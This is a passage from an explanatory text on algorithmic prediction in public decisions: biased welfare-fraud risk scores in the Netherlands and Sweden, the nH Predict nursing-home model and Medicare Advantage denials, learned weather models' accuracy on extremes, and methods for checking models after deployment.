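Rotterdam used a risk score from 2017 to 2021 to choose which people already on welfare to investigate, according to *rotterdam risk score*. Lighthouse Reports found in an earlier investigation that the score's inputs included mental health history, relationships and languages. The score was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

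In Sweden, the Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to select parents for checks on benefits for the care of sick children. Amnesty International reports that a supervisory body concluded in 2018 that the algorithm did not treat applicants equally, and that the agency rejected the analysis. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published evidence that the system disproportionately flagged marginalised groups. It was also poor at finding men and rich people who had cheated, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authorities suspend 'discriminatory' AI model*. The data protection authority stepped in in June 2025 and announced in November that the agency had stopped using the system. This was seven years after the first official finding, whereas Amsterdam decided to stop within a few months of its pilot.

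### Amnesty's proposed ban

In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on automated risk profiling in policing, migration and welfare (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026). It argues that data about people always reflect existing discrimination, so nobody can design a neutral system. It also argues that human behaviour is too changeable to predict, and that people cannot challenge a suspicion when they don't know how it arose.

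The argument about human behaviour applies less well to Smart Check than to a tool that predicts crime. Any error in an application is already there when the model scores it, and an investigator can often check for it. The other two arguments do apply. The labels came from earlier staff decisions, and although the city could explain a score, an applicant would still have needed to learn of it and have a way to contest it.

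The best reply to Amnesty is that a welfare office without a model still has to select people somehow, and its staff may discriminate too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. Amsterdam's test of its caseworkers supports his point. It found bias that a ban would have left in place and that the city might not otherwise have measured. But the journalists found that the pilot model selected no better than caseworkers, and the reply doesn't justify using such a model. A ban limited to machine learning would also leave simpler profiles in use. A rule-based profile at the Dutch student finance agency contributed to indirect discrimination between 2012 and 2023, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

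The caseworkers' process has safeguards. *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from the City of Amsterdam to the city council, says that a second employee checks every decision on an application and that staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The city also doesn't ask applicants about their religion or origin. These measures probably do little to prevent biased selection of applicants for investigation. The second employee checks whether the decision on a benefit is right, and an innocent applicant can receive the right decision after a needless investigation.

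Random selection would remove prejudice from the choice of whom to investigate. Werkend NL (2022) quotes researchers who consider it simpler and fairer than an algorithm, and who note that police in Amsterdam have searched every tenth person to avoid ethnic profiling. However, a lottery wastes most investigations when few applications deserve one. If 700 of 10,000 applications deserve investigation and staff can examine 700, a lottery will find about 49 of them, while a selection that is right 40 percent of the time will find 280. Even a lottery fails two of the four measures of equal treatment, including the one that Amsterdam chose. If 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of another deserve investigation, and the lottery selects 7 percent of each, then 80 percent of those selected from the first group and 90 percent of those selected from the second will be innocent. Needless investigations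 will therefore fall on 5.6 percent of the first group and 6.3 percent of the second.

A small random sample alongside another method would cost less, and would find errors that neither caseworkers nor a model had flagged. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, by a commission on risk profiling of welfare recipients (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues), recommended combining methods in this way to break feedback loops. The commission also considered complex models like Rotterdam's too hard to explain for this purpose.

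De Zwart would prefer that the city use prediction to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A resident flagged by mistake would then receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

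## Predicted length of stay and Medicare coverage

nH Predict is a model that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The company naviHealth runs it for several large US health insurers. An investigator can check whether a flagged welfare application contains an error, but nobody can check on the day a patient arrives when she will be well enough to leave. An estimate can still help her family prepare. According to former employees, however, naviHealth treated the estimate as a date by which payment should end. That harms patients who recover slowly, even if the model is right on average. UnitedHealth Group, which owns naviHealth, denies the accusation and is defending a lawsuit about it.

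### What the model predicts

The insurers sell Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to traditional Medicare that now enrol more than half of the people eligible. The government pays them a fixed sum per member, so they make more money when members use less care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost of a nursing home stay in traditional Medicare at about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home. Medicare pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home if the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that only a nursing home can practically provide.

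Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described how the model works. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The model finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. It produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay, a discharge date and the hours of therapy the patient will need.

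naviHealth's model uses the time past patients stayed as a proxy for the time they needed, but the two can differ. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the health cost model, told the reporters that "length of stay is not some biological variable". Some patients left because they had family at home to help them, and others because they could not pay or their insurance ran out. naviHealth has not disclosed exactly where its data come from or published a study of the model's accuracy.

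The inputs describe the patient at the start of the stay, so they can't include pneumonia caught in the second week. They can also miss facts that are already known. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told the Senate about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for 16 days after that. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care, but the plan did not pay for all of those days. Like Meehl's broken leg, the prescription was a fact anyone could have checked and a good reason to set the prediction aside.

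### How an average becomes a limit

Suppose ten patients all have a predicted stay of 17 days, and they actually need 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 25 and 30 days. The average is 17, so the prediction is right for the group. If the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, four patients lose a total of 27 days of care, including 13 days for the patient who needs 30.

The average stay then falls to 14.3 days. If the developer adds these shortened stays to the database, the next ten patients with the same needs have a predicted stay of 14.3 days, and capping their stays at that length reduces the average to 12.9. Each round brings the prediction closer to 8 days, the shortest stay in the group. It isn't public whether naviHealth updates its database this way.

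The performance goals that Ross and Herman found in naviHealth's internal documents were looser than a limit on each patient. In 2022, case managers were supposed to keep their patients' total days within 3 percent of the model's prediction. For 2023, naviHealth narrowed the margin to less than 1 percent. The ten patients in the example need 170 days in total, as predicted, so a case manager could meet either goal without cutting anyone's stay. But if one of them catches pneumonia and needs five more days, the total is 2.9 percent above the prediction, which would have met the 2022 goal but missed the 2023 one.

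Chance can easily push a case manager's total past so narrow a margin. One case manager in the STAT investigation had 27 patients. If their needs varied as much as in the example and each stayed exactly as long as necessary, their total stay would exceed the prediction by more than 1 percent about 45 percent of the time and by more than 3 percent about a third of the time. Chance has less effect over hundreds of patients, and a naviHealth spokesperson said the 1 percent goal was based on company-wide data and was only one of several performance measures. But former case managers said their supervisors held them to it individually. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

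The documents are good evidence that the goals existed. The evidence for how managers enforced them is weaker, because it comes from internal messages and a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. Several of those employees found the model useful and objected only to how naviHealth applied it.

Staff who meet such a goal by sending patients home early also make the model look accurate, because the actual stays then total within 1 percent of the prediction. To test the model, researchers would have to compare its predictions with how long patients needed skilled care.

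### Who decides when payment ends

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin who lived alone, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. The model predicted a stay of 16.6 days. A naviHealth physician cited that figure and wrote that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care. UnitedHealth did not own naviHealth until 2020. Former employees told Ross and Herman that the pressure to follow the model grew after the purchase.

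UnitedHealth says that the model guides care and does not decide coverage. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News, for its article *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, that the predictions "are estimates only". In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, may approve a longer stay but may not refuse one. It says they refer doubtful cases to a physician, who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators use the model to help them decide when to review a case, but choose the date themselves.

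Even on this account, the model can affect coverage, because a physician can end payment only after someone has reviewed the case. Suppose each review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly ending a patient's stay. A patient reviewed only on day 16 has a 10 percent risk, while one reviewed on days 10, 13 and 16 has a 27 percent risk. Gary Bent, a retired professor recovering from brain surgery in 2022, received three denials. His wife won the first two appeals and lost the third. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis.

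Ross and Herman also report that physicians deferred to the model. When staff complained in 2021 that a physician kept rejecting their recommendations for longer stays, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". In a training document, naviHealth told case managers that if a nursing home said a patient was unsafe to leave, they should point out that the prediction was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question does invite such evidence, but it also makes the average for similar patients the default and leaves the nursing home to prove an exception.

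### UnitedHealthcare's denial rates

The Senate subcommittee obtained figures on prior authorization, in which a provider asks the insurer to approve care before it begins. Insurers don't normally publish these figures. The table shows the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, initially denied to Medicare Advantage members. Post-acute care includes nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals.

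| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing homes only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The change did not show in the overall rate because post-acute care accounts for only a small part of all requests. But the figures provide little evidence about nH Predict, because they count refusals to admit patients, whereas the case managers' goals concerned the length of stays that had already begun. Unsigned notes in a January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation describe naviHealth's coordinators using the model to determine the best placement for a patient, but UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that any suggestion that the model decided admissions was an error.

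The timing is also unclear. The subcommittee treats 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed nursing home requests for UnitedHealthcare, but UnitedHealth said in a court filing that naviHealth began some post-acute work for it in July 2019. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software in 2021. One tool increased denials in tests, which the company attributed in its minutes to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. The rise in denials could therefore have several causes, and the subcommittee calls the figures troubling regardless of whether software or human discretion produced them.

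### An error rate based on appeals

The patients and families suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent. They infer this from the share of appealed denials that are reversed. But few patients appeal, so the figure is another case of selective labels.

Suppose patients appeal 2 in every 1,000 denials. Out of 10,000 denials there are then 20 appeals, and reviewers reverse 18 of them, or 90 percent. If *w* is the share of wrong denials among the 9,980 that nobody appealed, the overall share is

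$$\frac{18 + 9{,}980\,w}{10{,}000}$$

The overall error rate is 0.18 percent if all the denials that were not appealed were right, and 99.98 percent if all of them were wrong. At least 18 denials were overturned on appeal, but that is compatible with almost any overall error rate.

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case 90 percent is too high. However, some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost her first two appeals against UnitedHealthcare. Her daughter, who estimates that she made 100 phone calls, then found free legal help. A judge ordered the insurer to pay in full for the stay, which had cost almost $40,000. If her daughter had given up after the second appeal, Millam's case would have counted as a correct denial.

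The inspector general of the US health department avoided this problem by reviewing a random sample of the prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019, and found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. According to the subcommittee, patients appealed fewer than 10 percent of such denials in 2022, and insurers reversed the vast majority of those appealed.

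Both findings can be true. Suppose 13 of every 100 denials are wrong, and patients appeal 10 of the 100 and win 8 of those appeals. Five wrong denials then remain among the other 90, so the error rate is 80 percent for appealed denials and less than 6 percent for the rest. The 13 percent isn't an error rate for nH Predict either, because the sample covered many insurers and kinds of care but not decisions to end a stay.

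Even a complete count of wrong denials would measure the whole process, not just the model. If a model predicts 17 days for a patient who needs 19, the prediction is wrong by two days, but whether she loses coverage depends on how the staff use it. A physician can also wrongly deny care to a patient whose predicted stay was accurate.

### The lawsuit in 2026

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealthcare in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the remaining dispute is whether they did. The court therefore doesn't have to decide whether the model is accurate or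 whether each patient needed more care.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the model works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, and what its internal AI review board did. It may withhold the model's data, rules and source code, so the plaintiffs will have little means of testing its accuracy. The order did not decide whether UnitedHealth uses the model to make coverage decisions.

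The case was still in its pretrial stage in August 2026, and the court had made no finding on that question. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients. UnitedHealth then asked to add the defence that the law bars courts from second-guessing rates filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for adding defences had passed more than a year before. Three of the eight named plaintiffs were already estates, and in July the *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asked the court to replace a fourth, William Hull, with his executors.

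### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

The principle that coverage must depend on the individual is older than the model. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge held that nursing home patients are entitled to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, and that Medicare's contractors may not deny claims by blanket rules without legal authority. Medicare also covers skilled care that maintains a patient's condition without improving it, so a predicted recovery date is a poor guide to when such a patient stops qualifying.

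The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied this principle to software in rules for Medicare Advantage that took effect in January 2024. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the specific patient's circumstances, and may not use an algorithm that ignores them. They may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. CMS told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

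The word "alone" makes the rule hard to enforce. A physician who starts from the predicted date and then looks for reasons to support it will leave much the same record as one who starts from the patient's condition. A regulator could check for the prediction's influence by comparing patients who are in the same condition on the same day of their stay but whose original predictions differed. If physicians more often end coverage for those with shorter predictions, the predictions are probably influencing their decisions. Denials that cluster on the predicted date would be weaker evidence, since they might cluster there just because the model helps to schedule reviews.

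The Senate subcommittee recommended that CMS collect denial rates for each type of care, audit insurers whose rates rise sharply, and strengthen its rules against software unduly influencing human reviewers. In 2024, the subcommittee considered it unclear whether the new rules would reduce wrongful denials. The inspector general has since published further reports on post-acute care, and two senators have demanded records from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

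### Automated review in traditional Medicare

In January 2026, CMS began its own trial of automated review, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, private companies use software, including machine learning, to review requests for selected services in traditional Medicare, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. A clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. The trial doesn't cover nursing home stays, so it won't test predictions like those of nH Predict. But it creates a similar incentive to refuse care, because CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert. Spending could fall because the companies refused useless treatment or because they refused treatment that patients needed. To tell the two apart, CMS would need independent clinicians to examine a random sample of the refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

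## Weather forecasting with learned models

Since 2025, major weather services have used models trained on past weather to help forecast storms and heatwaves. They often predict better than physical simulations of the atmosphere, even though, like a sepsis score or a bail score, their output depends only on their input data. Several features of weather forecasting make these predictions safer to act on than those in hospitals or courts, but some of these features are missing when the weather is more extreme than anything in the training data.

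### Stepping the atmosphere forward

A conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. A supercomputer solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate the state a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading model of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

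A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. If *x*(*t*) is the state of the atmosphere at time *t* and θ stands for the weights, each step has the form

$$x(t+\Delta t) = M(x(t),\,\theta)$$

Developers adjust θ until the output is as close as possible to the recorded next state. A step typically covers six hours, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps, each starting from the previous step's output.

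The recorded states come mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physical model. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learned from these data and produces a single forecast. GenCast, also from DeepMind, starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a possible state of the atmosphere, so repeated runs give an ensemble, a set of different forecasts. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) has a single-forecast version and an ensemble version. The ensemble version learned from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 and from the IFS's estimates of the weather for 2016 to 2023 (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*).

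All of these learned models depend on physical models, which helped produce the training data and usually supply the starting state. None of the learned models solves a physical equation itself.

### Accuracy and daily use

In ECMWF's tests, the AIFS ensemble beat the IFS ensemble by up to 25 percent at forecasting conditions higher in the atmosphere. It also predicted temperatures near the ground better, but Lang and Magnusson report that the IFS better predicted wind speed 10 metres above the ground.

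Learned models are especially good at predicting where tropical cyclones will go. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a probability map and compared the map with the storm's actual path. WeatherNext 2, a later DeepMind ensemble, gave the actual positions a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. GenCast did so for 78 percent.

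Results from the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season are similar. DeepMind's average error in forecasting a storm's position five days ahead was 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physical model, according to preliminary figures in Jacobs (2025), *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*. That comparison left out ECMWF's model, which is usually more accurate than the US one. But James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, found that DeepMind's ensemble beat all other computer models on track and intensity over the season, as Freedman (2025) reported in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*.

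ECMWF put the single-forecast version of AIFS into operation in February 2025. It added an ensemble of 51 forecasts that July, to run alongside the IFS (ECMWF, 2025), and upgraded both versions in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The Hurricane Center, part of the US weather agency NOAA, started using learned models in June 2025. In 2026, it added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus forecasts, which combine several models, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The center also uses learned models from ECMWF and NOAA's National Weather Service.

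In October 2026, the National Hurricane Center relied heavily on DeepMind's model to forecast Hurricane Isaias. Many physical models predicted a weaker storm on a different track, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle as a Category 2 hurricane, as the learned model had predicted. One storm is weak evidence, but the season-long results also favor the learned model.

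### Squared error and ensembles

Suppose tomorrow's wind will be either 0 or 100 km/h, with equal chance. A forecast of *f* has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac12 f^2 + \tfrac12(100-f)^2 = (f-50)^2 + 2500$$

The error is smallest at *f* = 50, a wind speed that will not occur. A harbour that closes when the forecast reaches 80 km/h would stay open on every such day, although half of them bring a dangerous wind. To weigh false alarms against misses, the harbour master needs the probability of a dangerous wind, which the average doesn't provide.

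Models trained on squared error, such as GraphCast and the single version of AIFS, tend to produce maps that are too smooth. Running such a model many times from slightly different starting states doesn't solve the problem, because the smoothing also shrinks the differences between the runs.

ECMWF trained the AIFS ensemble on a different measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If *X* and *X*′ are two independent forecasts from the same model and *y* is what happens, the score is

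$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, and the second subtracts half the average difference between forecasts. In the wind example, a model that always forecasts 50 scores 50. A model that forecasts 0 half the time and 100 half the time is also wrong by 50 on average, but its forecasts differ by 50 on average, so it scores 50 − 25 = 25. Exaggerating the spread makes the score worse, and forecasts of 0 and 200 would score 100 − 50 = 50.

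During training, random noise inside the AIFS network produces two different forecasts, which the developers score together. In use, ECMWF runs an ensemble of 51 forecasts. If 26 of them show winds above 80 km/h, a harbour master can put the chance of a dangerous wind at about half, provided the ensemble is calibrated.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

A better training target doesn't supply examples of weather that is missing from the records. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens without such examples. They trained FourCastNet, an early learned model, on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

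- all the data
- the data without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data
- a set of the same size that kept the strong cyclones and left out other moments at random
- two sets without strong cyclones in either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. They started each forecast from 51 slightly different states.

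The networks trained on strong cyclones predicted the 20 storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, strengthening slowed sharply near the 988 hPa limit, and pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a storm was already past the limit at the start, these networks predicted that it would weaken. They forecast Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, as a moderate Category 3, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

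Standard accuracy tests would have missed this failure, because all three groups of networks were about equally accurate on global weather. Extremes are too rare to affect an average much. For example, if one forecast in 1,000 concerns an extreme, a model with a typical error of 2 degrees on ordinary days and 10 degrees on extremes has an overall root mean square error of 2.02 degrees. A model with typical errors of 1.9 and 20 degrees has an overall error of 2.00 degrees, so it looks slightly better although its errors on extremes are twice as large.

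The networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones could still predict intense storms there because they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. For 3 of 13 storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on everything. Storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, didn't help, probably because they form and grow differently. A storm that is new to one region may therefore be predictable if similar storms have occurred in another.

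Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness, but they tested only one. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for rainfall. Its model trained without 96 of the most extreme storm records, including Hurricane Harvey, and still generated storms in the excluded range. But the researchers had set the model to produce extreme storms, so the test doesn't show that the model could predict when such a storm was coming.

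### Record heat, cold and wind

Learned models can also be tested on weather records set after their training period. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the IFS's single high-resolution forecast. They counted a record whenever a grid point passed its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land, though a single heatwave can set many records in neighbouring places.

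Over all days, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better. For every kind of record-breaking weather, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near that record.

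Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. The learned models estimated an average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulated one of them. This difference explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but it doesn't by itself explain their larger errors when a record occurred. If the wind is equally likely to be 0 or 100 km/h, a forecast of the average is always 50 and never predicts the stronger wind. Yet on days when the wind reaches 100, that forecast is wrong by 50, while a random choice between 0 and 100 has a root mean square error of 71. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking when they used a common reference for the actual weather and when they took false alarms into account, so HRES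 probably contained better information about the coming extremes.

Wessel and colleagues got a different result when they compared ensembles, testing GenCast and WeatherNext 2 against the IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included an IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because weather services usually correct raw forecasts. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. The figures are for forecasts three days ahead, except in the second row, which covers 12 hours to five days ahead.

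| | IFS | Corrected IFS | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the IFS | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each record predicted | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The raw IFS ensemble missed far more records than the learned ensembles did. The correction removed that gap, so the gap came mostly from errors that are easy to fix. However, the corrected IFS ensemble predicted too many records, while the learned ensembles were nearly calibrated.

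The result depends on the data used to establish what the weather was. The IFS's own estimates, used for the table, contain 795,818 heat records for 2022, and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost most of their lead, and the IFS had better Brier scores for records at midnight UTC. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles again did better, with Brier scores for records 7 to 10 percent better than the IFS's in forecasts three days ahead. But about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in those ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the IFS.

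The study changes what can be concluded about record heat, but it covers one variable in one year and doesn't contradict the cyclone experiment. A July temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in southern Spain, so the learned models' training data may have included suitable examples from elsewhere. In the cyclone experiment, by contrast, Sun and colleagues had removed strong cyclones across the whole tropics from the training data.

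Learned models remain weak at forecasting cyclone winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast and WeatherNext 2 tended to underestimate peak winds, while the IFS ensemble's average error stayed below 10 percent. DeepMind forecast intensity successfully in the 2025 Atlantic season, possibly because its training data included added records of how past hurricanes developed. Kate Musgrave, a scientist who evaluates these models at Colorado State University, gives this explanation in KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025).

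### Conditions that favour learned forecasts

Learned weather models predict the quantity forecasters want, such as temperature or wind at a given place and time, so developers don't need a proxy, as they do when they use health costs to estimate health needs. The weather can be observed whatever anyone decides, whereas bail courts can't observe how defendants they detained would have behaved if released. Forecasters also see the outcome within days, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid. Acting on a forecast doesn't distort the data for the next model, because a hurricane warning can change how many people die but doesn't affect the wind.

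The inputs also contain most of what determines the weather over the next few days, so a forecaster rarely knows a decisive fact about one case that the model lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

Physical models provide a separate forecast to compare with the learned one, but a learned model that takes its starting states from a physical model can become less accurate when the physical model changes. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, found that starting states from a new version of ECMWF's physical model, the IFS, increased the temperature errors of its existing learned model, AIFS, by up to 20 percent. ECMWF retrained AIFS on data from the new IFS before releasing both, which removed the problem except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic.

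Forecasters also interpret the models' output before issuing forecasts to the public. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so specialists decide which to trust and how to combine them.

### Where these conditions fail for rare extremes

Forecasters can still check each forecast of extreme weather quickly, but they have too few cases to learn much. The 20 cyclones in the test by Sun and colleagues occurred over six years. A model that misses one such storm in five would still get three in a row right about half the time, so a season without a miss is weak evidence that the model is safe.

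The training data are also less reliable for extremes. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, so a model can match it closely and still predict winds that are too weak. Researchers may not agree on which extremes occurred, as the disagreement over heat records shows.

Forecasters' judgement is also less of a safeguard, because they often can't tell why a learned model predicts what it does. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that this makes him and his colleagues uncomfortable. They can rely on a model's record instead, as the Hurricane Center did with Isaias, but no model has a record on storms stronger than any it has encountered. Agreement among learned models offers limited reassurance, since Zhang and colleagues found that such models tend to err on the same events.

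Physical models are therefore most useful as a check when the weather is unprecedented, although the heat results show that they are not always more accurate than learned models. They could also supply some of the extreme examples missing from the training data. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest adding simulated extremes, but developers would first have to check that the simulated storms are realistic.

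## Checking a model after deployment

Many lenders, hospitals and welfare offices, unlike weather services, learn outcomes late or for only some cases, so a model can stop working long before anyone notices. Operators can test a model on live cases before they rely on it, watch its inputs and outputs, collect true outcomes for a small sample, and pass doubtful cases to people. These checks catch different failures, but none can show that a model predicts the wrong quantity.

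### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model scores real cases as they arrive, but the staff who make the decisions don't see the scores. The operator later compares the scores with the outcomes. *The silent trial* describes this process for a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis (kidney swelling caused by a blockage) in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, which is no better than guessing. Its developers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two sets of silent-trial data.

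Silent trials also expose faults that a test on old records can miss. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, mentions broken data links and test sets that exclude patients for reasons nobody could have known at the time of prediction. For example, a developer might leave out patients who went home within a day, but a live model has to score them too.

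In a silent trial, nobody acts on the model's scores, so the trial can test the predictions without the scores changing the outcomes. It is a poor test of the decisions people will make once they use the scores. In the Pittsburgh pneumonia example, doctors would have kept sending asthmatics to intensive care during a silent trial, so the model's low predicted risk for them would have looked correct.

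A silent trial also covers only its own period. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, which stored predicted lengths of stay for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024 without showing them to clinicians. That trial couldn't detect a shift that began that July.

### The population stability index

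Once staff are using the scores, the quickest check is whether the inputs still resemble the training data, because it requires no outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The operator divides an input into bands and compares the share of current cases in each band, *a*, with the share in the training data, *e*:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

A band adds nothing if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if the share has risen or fallen. Suppose half of a lender's applicants used to rent their homes and half owned them, and now 70 percent rent. Then

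$$\text{PSI} = 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} - 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.067 + 0.102 \approx 0.17$$

By convention, a PSI above 0.1 counts as a significant shift, so this lender would investigate. The index and its cut-off come from credit scoring. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) cites Naeem Siddiqi's 2006 handbook on credit scorecards for the practice.

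A population stability index (PSI) of 0.1 does not correspond to any particular loss of accuracy, and a fixed cut-off ignores the number of cases. If an office sorts 100 new cases into ten equally common bands, chance alone will push the PSI above 0.1 more than a third of the time. The PSI also misses changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. If a recession makes the same applicants riskier, the PSI of their inputs stays at zero.

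### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Lee tested whether checks like the PSI pick out the models that fail. The models used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

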